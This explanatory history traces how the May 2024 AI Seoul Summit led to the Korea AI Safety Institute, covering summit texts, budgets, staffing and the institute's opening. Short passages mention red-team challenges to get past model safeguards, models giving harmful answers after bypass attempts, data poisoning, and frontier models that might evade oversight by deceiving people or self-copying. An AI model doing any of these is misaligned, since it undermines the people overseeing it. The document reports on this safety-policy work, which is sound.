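# How the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit led to the Korea AI Safety Institute

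## Korean AI policy before the summit, November 2023 to April 2024

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) is a South Korean government-backed body that deals with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). President Yoon Suk Yeol promised it on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. It opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, south of Seoul, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body. Its remit covers risks from AI's technical limitations, misuse and loss of control, according to Asia Economy's report on the opening, *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

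Korea's plan for an AI safety institute predates the summit. A Korean official announced it in February 2024, twelve weeks before Yoon's speech, but the government's main AI strategy that spring did not include it. The institute launched after the summit, which supports The Korea Times' description of it as a follow-up in *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024).

### The first AI safety institutes

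An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises on policy. It can report that a model is dangerous, but it usually has no power to regulate, so another authority would have to impose any ban or fine.

The first AI safety institutes grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 (the Bletchley summit). Ministers from 28 countries attended, along with company heads and scientists. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, each presented plans for a national institute, according to the Korean delegation's account, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). The ministry (MSIT) later planned and funded Korea AISI. Asia Economy dates the British institute to November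 2023 and the American one to February 2024.

Japan was next to launch an AI safety institute, on 14 February 2024. It placed the institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body, according to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) from METI, Japan's economy and industry ministry. Korea later made a similar choice with ETRI. The Japanese Cabinet Office's slides on the institute's future work, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), list its provisional tasks. Staff would first survey checking tools, standards and countermeasures against disinformation, and draft criteria for judging whether an AI system is safe. They would also work out how to carry out these evaluations and cooperate with the British and American institutes.

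SPRi's *인공지능 산업 동향 브리프* (2024), a monthly digest from a Korean software policy institute, covered two further steps taken in April. On 1 April the American and British governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop a common approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and exchange staff. On 7 April Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million for a Canadian institute.

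### How Korea came to co-host the next summit

Korea left Bletchley as co-host of the next meeting, and its delegation had already given opening and closing statements at the ministerial session in that capacity. The Ministry of Science and ICT presented the role as important to Korea's standing in AI. The opening lines of its statement describe Korea as a "powerhouse" in AI and a future leader in discussions of global norms. The ministry did not explain how Korea got the role.

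In November 2023, officials had in mind a "mini virtual summit", a teleconference six months later that would review progress since Bletchley and prepare the agenda for a second full summit. By April 2024 it had grown into a two-day meeting, with leaders joining by video on 21 May and ministers gathering in person on 22 May. In February MSIT was still preparing an "AI Safety Summit", but in April the presidential office announced it as the "AI Seoul Summit". Asia Economy's *Korea-UK Joint 'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held* reported that it would cover innovation and inclusion as well as safety.

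MSIT's statement on Bletchley, dated 8 November 2023, also contains an early mention of safety institutes. In it, Lee Jong-ho, then minister of science and ICT, promised "careful deliberation of new topics" from the summit, such as AI safety research institutes and a framework for AI safety testing. This is weak evidence of a Korean plan, because Lee agreed to consider institutes but did not commit Korea to founding one.

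### The Digital Bill of Rights and the February announcement

In September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the Korean government announced the Digital Bill of Rights at a cabinet meeting. It is a charter of values for a digital society, based on the principles of freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Yoon presented it by video at Bletchley, where the Korean delegation told its partners that Korea wanted minimal regulation to avoid holding back the industry's growth. Lee also argued there for low-power AI chips, a field in which Korea had a commercial interest.

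MSIT's 2024 work plan, which Lee announced on 13 February, took the same approach. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces 2024 Work Plan* lists 773.7 billion won for AI in everyday services such as health and education, 58 billion won for technology to overcome the limits of generative AI, and 9 billion won for AI research hubs in Korea and the United States, but no safety institute. Three days later, more than twenty experts met MSIT's vice minister, Park Yoon-kyu, to prepare for the summit. They discussed AI safety evaluation, the measures companies should take, and the social risks of high-performance AI, but Asia Economy's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms* does not mention a Korean institute among their topics.

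On 26 February, Ryu Je-myung, who headed MSIT's network policy office, announced plans for an "AI Safety Research Institute", the other common English translation of Korea AISI's Korean name. He was speaking in Barcelona at MWC, the mobile industry's annual trade fair, in a ministerial session on responsible AI alongside Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House. He also set out the Digital Bill of Rights and argued that regulation should be "agile but not hasty". According to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Safety at MWC* (2024), the institute was meant to overcome limitations of generative AI such as bias and misinformation, and to strengthen cooperation with the research institutions of other major countries.

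The first of those purposes was narrower than the plans for the British and American institutes. It concerned bias and misinformation, which are faults of products already in use, while those institutes were also preparing to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The report of Ryu's remarks did not include a date, a budget or a host organisation.

Still, the remark deserves some weight because Ryu made it in a prepared international setting and MSIT publicised the session the next day. It shows that the ministry was publicly planning an institute before the summit's participants had adopted any text, but not that the plan arose independently of the summits. Japan had opened its institute twelve days earlier, MSIT was already preparing the May meeting, and Ryu ended by looking forward to continuing the discussion there. The February plan seems best understood as a product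 of the process that began at Bletchley, which influenced the Korean ministry well before it was reflected in the Korean president's speech.

### The council of April 2024

On 4 April MSIT launched the AI Strategy High-Level Consultative Council, a joint body of government and industry meant to steer national AI policy. It had 32 members: 23 private experts, seven senior officials and two chairs, Lee and Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University. Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao had representatives on it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, described the council as a governance body for AI regulation with six subcommittees.

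The council's aims were mainly to promote AI, so "regulation" is a misleading description of its work. The Korea Times' *Korea to invest $527 mil. to integrate AI into all sectors* lists those aims as leading innovation in the global AI market, moving every industry to AI and spreading AI services in daily life. The ministry hoped to make Korea one of the world's top three AI nations, and cited a study putting the possible gain at 310 trillion won a year. The members' fields of expertise included ethics and safety, and Smart City Korea's *Government launches ‘AI Strategy Highest Level Council’* (2024) adds that the council would advise on the safe use of AI.

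On the same day, MSIT announced 710.2 billion won of spending on 69 projects for 2024. About a third of it, 230.9 billion won, was for improving people's AI skills and for "safe" AI infrastructure, including AI ethics. Because this amount includes public training, it is not a measure of safety spending alone.

A week later, on 11 and 12 April, MSIT and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, held Korea's first public "red team" challenge for generative AI, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to SPRi, about 1,000 participants wrote prompts to get past the safeguards of models from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and 42Maru and draw out discriminatory, illegal or false content, among other faults, while some 120 specialists judged the attempts. MSIT intended to turn the results into guidelines for industry. Such testing is part of a safety institute's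 daily work. The ministry could organise some of it without an institute, although a two-day event could not replace a permanent testing staff.

Also on 12 April, Korea and the United States started a working group on AI. Digital Policy Alert lists international standards, research cooperation and governance among the group's subjects, but not a safety institute.

### Safety in the AI-Semiconductor Initiative

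Yoon announced the largest of the spring's plans, the AI-Semiconductor Initiative, on 9 April at a meeting on the semiconductor industry. It would invest 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) in AI and AI chips by 2027, and a separate 1.4 trillion won fund would support AI chip companies. Asia Economy reported that Yoon also promised to develop AI safety technologies, to use the Seoul summit to secure Korean leadership on AI ethics, and to upgrade the new council to a National AI Committee under the president.

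The South Korean government followed with a detailed text on 25 April, the *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), marked as a draft. It divides the technical work into nine projects. The first two concern general-purpose AI and smaller, low-power models, the third concerns AI safety, and the last six concern chips and the hardware and software around them.

The ministries' reasoning was partly about risk and partly commercial. They raised concerns similar to those at the Bletchley summit, pointing to deepfakes and to a report for the US State Department that warned of weaponised AI and of losing control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. They also called safety a precondition for competitive advantage and counted it among the specialised fields in which Korea might overtake the leading countries.

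The project consists of research, which MSIT was to begin in 2025:

| Area | Planned research | Target for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Methods for explaining how a neural network reaches a result | Yes |
| Deepfakes | Detection that gives its grounds; prediction and blocking of their spread | None listed |
| Bias | Finding and removing bias at every stage, from data collection to training | None listed |
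| Alignment | Ways for people to control and correct highly autonomous AI | Yes |
| Robustness | Prevention and detection of attacks on models, and recovery from them | None listed |

The alignment work was the most ambitious item. The standard method then was to train models on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of their answers. The ministries wanted to go beyond this to automated alignment, in which one AI system would control a more general one. Under robustness, they listed four kinds of attack: stealing a model's parameters to build a copy, extracting sensitive data from its training set, altering an input slightly to deceive it, and planting corrupted data that degrades its performance. Much of this overlapped with what a safety institute might study, but the project did not include testing other developers' models before or after release, which was the central task of the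 British and American agreement.

The ministries also gave no budget for it, while the project to build cloud data centres with Korean chips had a proposed budget of 940.5 billion won for 2025 to 2031.

The Seoul summit appears in the plan's chapter on AI norms, alongside the proposed AI Basic Act, the general AI law then before the National Assembly. The ministries wanted the summit to go beyond earlier declarations of direction and reach a minimum agreement on what states and companies could do to make AI safe. The plan does not mention a safety institute, either as a way to carry out such an agreement or for any other purpose, although Ryu had announced one two months earlier.

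The plan omits a safety institute, although it provides for the National AI Committee, an AI research hub, regional AI research centres, a centre for verifying chips and a Korean-American centre for AI chips on the US west coast. A safety institute would have fitted among these organisations. It may have been left out because the plan was for technology and chips, but it is more likely that MSIT intended to create one and the government as a whole had not yet adopted or funded the idea. The public record does not settle the matter.

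When Yoon gave his pledge in May, an official in the presidential office traced the institute to the initiative's safety project, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. The project shared the institute's subject and may well have made it easier to justify, but Ryu's announcement in Barcelona is the more likely origin of the plan for an actual organisation.

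## The summit texts and Korea's pledge, 21 and 22 May 2024

The Ministry of Science and ICT had been publicly planning a safety institute for three months before Yoon first mentioned it, in front of other heads of government at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The next day his science minister named the body that would house it. The texts Korea signed on those two days supported such institutes but did not require any country to found one.

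### Two sessions and four texts

The leaders met by video on the evening of 21 May. Yoon and Sunak co-chaired the meeting, with Yoon joining from the Blue House state guest house in Seoul. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*, the other participants included Kamala Harris, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Company heads also joined, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Lee Jae-yong of Samsung Electronics and Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin.

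Ministers met in person on 22 May at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Lee Jong-ho chaired the session with Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Korea's foreign ministry held a separate AI Global Forum there the same day, with mostly the same participants, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Governments and companies produced four texts:

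| Text | Date | Adopted by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Ten countries and the European Union | Principles for safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | 21 May | The same ten countries and the European Union | Cooperation in the science of AI safety |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | How developers of the most advanced models will handle severe risks |
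| Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the European Union | Practical steps on safety, innovation and inclusivity |

The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten also joined the Ministerial Statement, along with 17 others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

The hosts invited China only to the ministers' session, as at Bletchley. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments present, but China did not join the Ministerial Statement. Some governments seem to have joined the statement without attending, since *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability*, from The Asia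 Business Daily, puts attendance at only 19 countries.

Under the companies' text, signatories would take advice from governments and safety institutes when setting thresholds, the points at which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. Samsung and Naver were among the signatories, as Ramage (2024) noted in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. (Tom Ramage works for the Korea Economic Institute of America, a registered agent of a Korean state research body.) Without a Korean institute, the two companies would have had to seek such official advice abroad or from a ministry with no permanent testing staff.

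### The leaders' clauses on institutes

Only paragraph 4 of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024) deals with institutes. In it, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". They also "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research by "nurturing networks" between these organisations.

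In paragraph 4, the leaders endorsed work already under way on research programmes or regulators as well as institutes, so a government could sign without doing anything new. Korea's plan qualified because Ryu had announced it in February, but the paragraph did not oblige Korea to carry it out.

The annex has more detail on what institutes might do together. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders "commend the collective work" of creating or expanding government-backed institutions. They express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, and then list what those steps "may include":

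- exchanging evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it can fail) or creating them jointly, with the data sets and criteria they need
- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- strengthening one another's capacity for research, testing and guidance
- setting up shared technical resources and promoting security in research

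The leaders further softened the first two items with "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", which left each government to decide how much to share. This was understandable, since information about a model's weaknesses can be commercially sensitive or useful to an attacker.

In the last paragraph, the leaders "articulate our shared ambition" to develop the network "among key partners". They do not name the partners, set a date, provide a budget or require members to have an institute.

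The leaders used neither "shall" nor "undertake" in the two texts, though binding agreements usually state duties with such words. Korea could have signed both texts and never opened an institute without breaking either.

### The British announcement and the talks behind it

The British government described the result in stronger terms. Its press release of 21 May, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, said that the agreement had "committed nations to work together" to launch the network. The leaders had written that their steps "may include" sharing information about models and monitoring incidents, while the British government said that the network's work "will include" them. The press took up this version, and LBC's *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests* (2024) reported that ten nations and the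 European Union had agreed to establish a network.

This overstated what the leaders had signed. Sunak's government had founded the first institute and had an interest in presenting the network as the next success of a British idea. But it was right that a network was coming, and one launched in San Francisco that November. In their mission statement, its members described themselves as "affirming and building on" the Statement of Intent (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network's membership also shows that the Seoul text bound countries only loosely. Kenya joined without having signed the Statement of Intent, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were not founding members in their own right.

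Japan AISI's *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), a short trip report by the Japanese delegation, notes that many countries at the talks saw a need for a global network of safety organisations and for a division of roles within it. Other delegations mostly asked the Japanese what their institute would do next. The Japanese answered that this was undecided and roughly outlined possible work on standards and tools. They could not be more specific because the institute was still being set up, and they recorded their lack of detail as a shortcoming. They also learned that the United States was planning an October meeting of experts from the specialised bodies.

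In May 2024 the network had wide support but very little design. The report also suggests a pressure that does not appear in the texts. If governments were about to divide up roles among their institutes, and the Americans were about to invite the experts, a country without an institute risked having little say. The Japanese did not mention Korea in this connection, so it is an inference that Korean officials saw things this way, but Yoon's choice of words gives it some support.

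### What the ministers added

The ministers' statement on the second day covered the institutes' work in more detail. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes the full text. In paragraph 1.6, the ministers "affirm the unique role" of AI safety institutes "and other relevant institutions" in international cooperation on AI risk. Through these bodies, they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They also wanted the institutes' work to be interoperable, so that one country could use another's methods and results. They recognised that tests must take account of different cultures and languages.

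"Plan to" is closer to a promise than "may include", but it still states only an intention. The ministers used two stronger expressions elsewhere, though not about institutes. They said they were "committed" to supporting an environment for AI-driven innovation and to promoting AI education, and that they "resolve to work together" on future scientific reports about AI risk.

The parts of the statement that don't mention institutes were probably the more demanding ones for Korea. In them, the ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models, the most advanced ones, that were developed in their own countries and could pose severe risks. They gave the examples that a model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without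 permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

A government needs specialists to do this work. Two Korean companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so external evaluation of domestic models was a practical question for Korea. The point about languages was another reason for Korea to have its own testers, since a test written in English may miss faults that appear in Korean. These needs made an institute the obvious choice, though not a compulsory one, since a ministry, a university or a standards body could have taken on the tasks.

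### What Yoon and Lee promised

Yoon made the pledge at the start of the leaders' session. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), he first welcomed the "leading role" of the United Kingdom and the United States in establishing institutes. He then said that Korea "also plans to launch an AI Safety Institute", which would function as "a node of the global network". The foreign ministry's unofficial translation gives no other details of the pledge, such as the institute's launch date, budget, host or research topics.

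Yoon spoke of the global network as though it already existed, but the leaders at that session were only declaring an ambition to develop one. In February, Ryu had given the institute a technical purpose as well as an international one. Yoon linked it to the general aim of minimising AI's harm to society and democracy, and the only function he gave it was to connect Korea's work with that of other countries.

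An official in the presidential office told Asia Economy that the institute would open before the end of 2024 as a national research institution. The government was still working on the budget and discussing "where and how to set it up". The official expected companies and universities to take part through their own safety centres, and said that SK, Samsung and Naver had already started such initiatives. The official also said the institute would form alliances with its American, British and Japanese counterparts.

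Lee named the host a day later, telling a press briefing after the ministers' session that "we plan to open an AI Safety Institute" at ETRI, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). He also promised closer cooperation among safety institutes, measures such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content, and work on international standards. A headline in K-ERC's *What's new in Korea?* (2024), a research-policy newsletter, also attributes the "this year" deadline to the science minister.

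The presidential office was still discussing the site on 21 May, yet the minister could name it on 22 May. It seems likely that MSIT, which had worked on the plan since at least February, already had ETRI in mind and that the president's staff were either less informed or more cautious, though the government may have decided overnight. Lee's answer also made the plan more modest than "a national research institution" might suggest, because the institute would be part of an existing research body. That body could provide premises and staff at short notice, a considerable advantage with seven months left in the year.

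### Did the idea come from the AI-Semiconductor Initiative?

The same presidential official traced the institute to the AI-Semiconductor Initiative's safety project and said the government wanted it "from the perspective of securing safety technology". The initiative's detailed text supports only part of this account.

In the South Korean government's text of 25 April, the ministries name three main sources of risk: the inherent limits of the technology, people's misuse of it and its growing autonomy. Korea AISI's later remit has almost the same list. SPRi used a similar division in a report on foreign safety institutes published after the summit, so the scheme was evidently familiar in Korean policy circles, and the institute may not have taken it directly from the initiative.

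However, the organisation is missing, and the dates do not match. The research was to begin in 2025, but the official wanted the institute open in 2024. The chapter on international cooperation covers chips, joint research and exports, but does not provide for ties with foreign safety institutes, which were the core of Yoon's pledge.

Ryu's earlier announcement also counts against the official's account. But the official had an ordinary political reason to give that account, because the initiative was the president's own programme, whereas the February plan came from a ministry official at a trade fair. SPRi describes the summit as the point when the government's plan for an institute became official, which fits the sequence better.

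Another government plan appeared on the day of Yoon's speech. Lee presented it to the cabinet as a way to put the Digital Bill of Rights into practice, with 20 policy tasks addressing 52 issues, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Establish AI Copyright Norms... Digital Order Master Plan Unveiled*. Digital Watch's *South Korea announces plan for AI copyright and deepfake management* lists the eight tasks the government put first. They begin with "AI safety, trust, and ethics", followed by deepfakes, copyright, cyber threats, digital access, telemedicine, the right to disconnect from work and the right to be forgotten.

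Neither report mentions a safety institute, nor does The Korea Times' *Korea to establish AI copyright system by year-end*, which describes the measures on copyright, deepfakes and telemedicine in some detail. Journalists may have left out a line about it because copyright and telemedicine interested their readers more. MSIT may also have held the news for the president's speech that evening. If the institute was in the plan at all, the government did not make it prominent, even though the same minister named its host the next day.

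### How much the non-binding texts were worth

As late as April, sceptics expected the Seoul summit to be a diminished and largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley, according to CSIS. CSIS analysts Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw "some merit" in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity had diluted the focus on safety that made the first summit unusual. They also accepted that attendance and news coverage had fallen, though they thought this normal for a "mini summit".

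Yoon's office presented the wider agenda as an achievement. It also stressed that heads of government had adopted the Seoul Declaration, whereas it regarded the Bletchley Declaration as an agreement among ministers. Only ten countries joined the leaders' texts in Seoul, compared with 28, including China, for the Bletchley Declaration.

Others at the summit disagreed about how far governments should go. Ramage reported that Guterres called for "universal guardrails" and supported a UN office for AI, which would have been firmer and more inclusive than a statement of intent among eleven signatories. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who gave a keynote speech, argued that governments should distinguish between a technology and its applications, because the same language model can serve a medical device or a deepfake. He warned that if regulation succeeded, "everyone will become a loser".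 An institute without regulatory powers was easier to propose to an audience that included both views.

Allen and Adamson defended the summit largely by pointing to the safety institutes. They counted Japan, Korea and Canada as having announced institutes after the first two, said the European Commission's AI Office would do the same job for the European Union, and concluded that governments' capacity on AI safety would "soon increase dramatically". In their view, Bletchley had established the idea of a safety institute, and it became an international cooperative effort at Seoul.

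The number of institutes was growing, but the count was based on announcements. Japan's institute could not yet describe its programme in detail, and Korea's had neither a budget nor staff. The Statement of Intent could not supply these things, but it could give institutes a common list of tasks. It could also help officials who wanted an institute argue for one at home, since other governments were building the same kind of body and expected to work with theirs. Governments can agree on such a text in a few months because signing requires little of them, which also makes a signature poor evidence that anything will follow.

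Korea's own promise was easier to check than the leaders' undertaking to "strive", because no one could show that a government had failed to strive. Yoon's staff and his science minister had said that an institute would open at ETRI by the end of the year.

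## From pledge to opening, June to November 2024

After Lee Jong-ho named ETRI as the host, the institute needed a director, staff, premises and a programme. MSIT had about seven months to arrange them and met the year-end deadline, but the institute opened six days after the launch of the international network that Yoon had promised it would join.

### The rules on pay

ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said at a press conference on 27 June that Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, was one of the candidates for director, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. The institute would be in Pangyo, where many Korean software companies operate, rather than at ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon.

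Bang could name a company executive because the government had changed the rules on pay the day before. The new rules let state-funded research institutes spend the royalties from their technology on staff, which the newspaper described as effectively ending the cap on researchers' salaries. ETRI stood to gain the most because it had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. Bang said the change had made it possible to hire the best scholars.

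To illustrate the pay gap, the newspaper reported that Naver's chief executive earned 600 million won before bonuses in 2023. The head of the Institute for Basic Science, one of the best-paid leaders of a state-funded institute, earned half as much. Ha was not Naver's chief executive, so the comparison probably overstates the salary needed to hire him. The new rule also gave the safety institute no money of its own, so any extra pay would come out of ETRI's income, which ETRI's other laboratories could presumably claim too.

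### What Korea could learn from other institutes

On 23 July SPRi, the software policy institute, published a study of the foreign safety institutes. Yoo, Noh and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Safety Institutes*, concentrated on three of them:

| | United Kingdom | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The technology ministry | NIST, the national standards institute | The Information-technology Promotion Agency |
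| Organisation | A team run like a start-up, reporting directly to the minister | A small leadership group and a consortium of more than 200 organisations | Five teams, a monthly steering committee and regular meetings of the ministries involved |
| Emphasis | Its own tests of advanced models | Standards and test methods, developed with industry | Evaluation criteria and guidelines that fit with American ones |

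The British institute was the furthest ahead. In January 2024 it had about 100 staff, some 30 of them technical experts. It had priority access to leading companies' models and to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. In May it published test results for five unnamed language models. Some answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates, and most gave harmful answers after simple attempts to bypass their safeguards. The models did less well on university-level hacking problems and on long tasks without supervision. The institute had also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so new institutes such as Korea's did not have to build every tool themselves.

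Yoo and colleagues noted that all three governments had chosen AI specialists as directors and given them authority over the main decisions. For Korea, they recommended defining the institute's functions and creating a legal basis for bringing in people and technology from the private sector. They wanted it to develop an evaluation framework jointly with companies, since Naver and the leading American developers already had frameworks. They also recommended work on certification, international standards and exchanges with other institutes. They believed safety rules should support the growth of the AI industry.

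MSIT officials visited the same three countries to study how their institutes worked. Advisory committees and a preparatory committee then drew up the Korean institute's vision, functions and operating plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The article does not date the visits or name the committees' members, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan came from abroad. SPRi's influence is easier to trace, at least through people. *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, a later SPRi paper by Yoo, Noh and Cho, lists Noh Jae-won and Cho Ji-yeon, two of the July study's four authors, as staff of the new institute.

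### The plan of 18 October

On 18 October, MSIT presented its plan for the institute to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the prime minister, other ministers and private experts. The committee debated and approved a three-year plan for cloud computing at the same meeting, but MSIT shared the institute plan only for information, probably because ETRI could create a new unit without the committee's approval.

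The institute would have three divisions, for safety policy, evaluation and technology, on the fourth floor of the Global R&D Center in Pangyo. It would start with ten ETRI employees and staff on loan from other organisations, and would add about 20 people from 2025. MSIT was still looking for a director. The ministry set three goals:

- improving the scientific understanding of AI safety
- advancing safety policy and establishing safety systems
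- helping Korean AI companies make their products safe

To reach these three goals, the institute would define the risks of AI and evaluate systems for them, study policy, build partnerships in Korea and abroad, and develop technology against dangers such as deepfakes. Korea AISI's *Vision & Mission* keeps the goals and divides them into specific tasks. The institute has about thirty people for these tasks, which include deciding which risks the country should manage first, building data sets and tools for tests, advising companies, studying AI's effects on employment and identifying threats to national security.

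The plan went well beyond the connecting role Yoon had described in May. Its scientific work resembled the cooperation the leaders had outlined in the Seoul Statement of Intent. The third goal matched nothing in the leaders' clauses on institutes. It came from Korea's industrial policy, in which safety was partly a way to compete.

MSIT's overall vision was "a global AI safety hub representing the Asia-Pacific region". Japan had opened its institute eight months earlier and Singapore also had one, so Korea would have to compete for this position with neighbours that had started earlier. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written shortly before the network met, grouped Singapore's institute with the American and British ones as the more mature members. It also described Korea, Japan and Singapore as still hiring and setting priorities.

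### Advantages and costs of the ETRI location

Placing the institute within ETRI gave it a legal identity from the first day. ETRI already employed researchers and could sign contracts, so MSIT did not need a new law to create a separate public body. The AI Basic Act, which later gave the institute a basis in law, was still before the National Assembly, and waiting for it might have delayed the opening beyond 2024. ETRI could also lend staff immediately, while an independent body would have had to recruit its own.

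In return, the institute gave up some control over its people and money. Applicants apply through ETRI's recruitment website, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career*, and the June reform tied any higher salaries to ETRI's royalties. The director also works inside an organisation that has its own president. Britain's institute reported directly to a minister, and SPRi had pointed to the authority of foreign directors. The Korean director's formal position was weaker, though it is unclear how much freedom ETRI gave the director in practice.

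Criticism at the time was mainly about staffing. On opening day, The Asia Business Daily wrote that the affiliation with ETRI had exposed "some limitations", and that the institute had too few people to strengthen international cooperation and support AI safety properly. ETRI had assigned it eight employees, two fewer than planned. The number was due to reach 18 by January and eventually about 30. The British institute had about 130 staff by then and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year, which helped it attract talented people.

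The comparison with Britain was a fair warning about recruitment, but Britain was an unusually high standard. CSIS reported that the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff and that most annual budgets were around $10 million, compared with about $65 million for the British institute. The staff range is too low to include everyone at the British institute and may count only technical experts. With its planned staff of 30, the Korean institute would still have been of ordinary size, but the eight people it had at its opening were too few for three divisions.

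It is less clear that ETRI was to blame. CSIS counted Singapore's institute among the more mature ones, even though it was inside a university research centre. Japan's was part of an existing agency. CSIS did distinguish hosts that were government bodies for technology and standards, as in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, from research organisations such as ETRI. It thought the type of host might affect an institute's focus and capacity, but didn't say which type was better. A research organisation seems a good place to develop tests, while an institute close to a minister can probably get its findings into policy faster.

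### Who represented Korea in San Francisco

Under the October plan, the institute would open before the network's meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Its staff would then attend the meeting to discuss AI-generated content, the evaluation of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products) and methods of risk assessment. MSIT appointed a director only on 12 November, eight days before the meeting. The late appointment may have delayed the opening ceremony until 27 November, but the ministry gave no public reason for the delay.

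The new director was Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. He had three degrees in computer science and engineering from Seoul National University, according to MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024). Most of his public work had been on ethics and trustworthiness. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024), he headed the Right AI Research Center, chaired the AI Ethics Policy Forum and was an expert member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. His term runs to 11 November 2027. In June Bang had looked to an executive at a company that builds large models, but MSIT chose an academic who knew the policy debate. His background suited an institute with much negotiating to do, though it made hiring technical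 staff more important.

Kim went to San Francisco as director of an institute that had not yet opened. The Korea Times and The Asia Business Daily both reported his attendance, and a headline in K-ERC's newsletter indicates that MSIT also took part. Despite the delay, Korea was one of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which described its founders as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". Kenya and Australia also joined, although according to CSIS neither had clearly said whether it would set up an institute.

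The members chose the United States as chair and left the choice of a vice-chair to the Paris summit in February 2025. Kim told reporters that they had discussed deepfakes and other synthetic content and exchanged technology for marking AI-generated material with watermarks and labels. Korea agreed to work with Japan and Singapore to study why AI systems answer the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings. This project was an early result of the ministers' statement in Seoul in May, which had asked for tests that took account of language and culture. Korea was also to sign memorandums of understanding with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore, covering exchanges of technology, staff and policy.

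On the trip, Kim also spoke with European officials about ways for Korean companies that complied with Korean AI law to obtain exemptions from European rules. This was related to the network's purpose. CSIS had argued that common definitions and test methods would lower barriers to trade, because without them a company could have to prove the safety of one product in ten different ways. An exemption goes further than a common method, however, and the European Union would have to be satisfied that the Korean rules were strict enough.

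CSIS also proposed giving members with more expertise, staff and money a greater say in the network. If the members followed this advice, Korea would have little influence until its institute grew.

### The opening and the consortium

The institute opened on 27 November at a ceremony in Pangyo. More than 40 people from companies, universities and research institutes attended, as did officials from MSIT and the presidential office. Another guest was Yeom Jae-ho, who had co-chaired the AI council in April and was now vice-chair of the National AI Committee. According to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea officially launches AI Safety Institute*, it was the sixth national institute of its kind.

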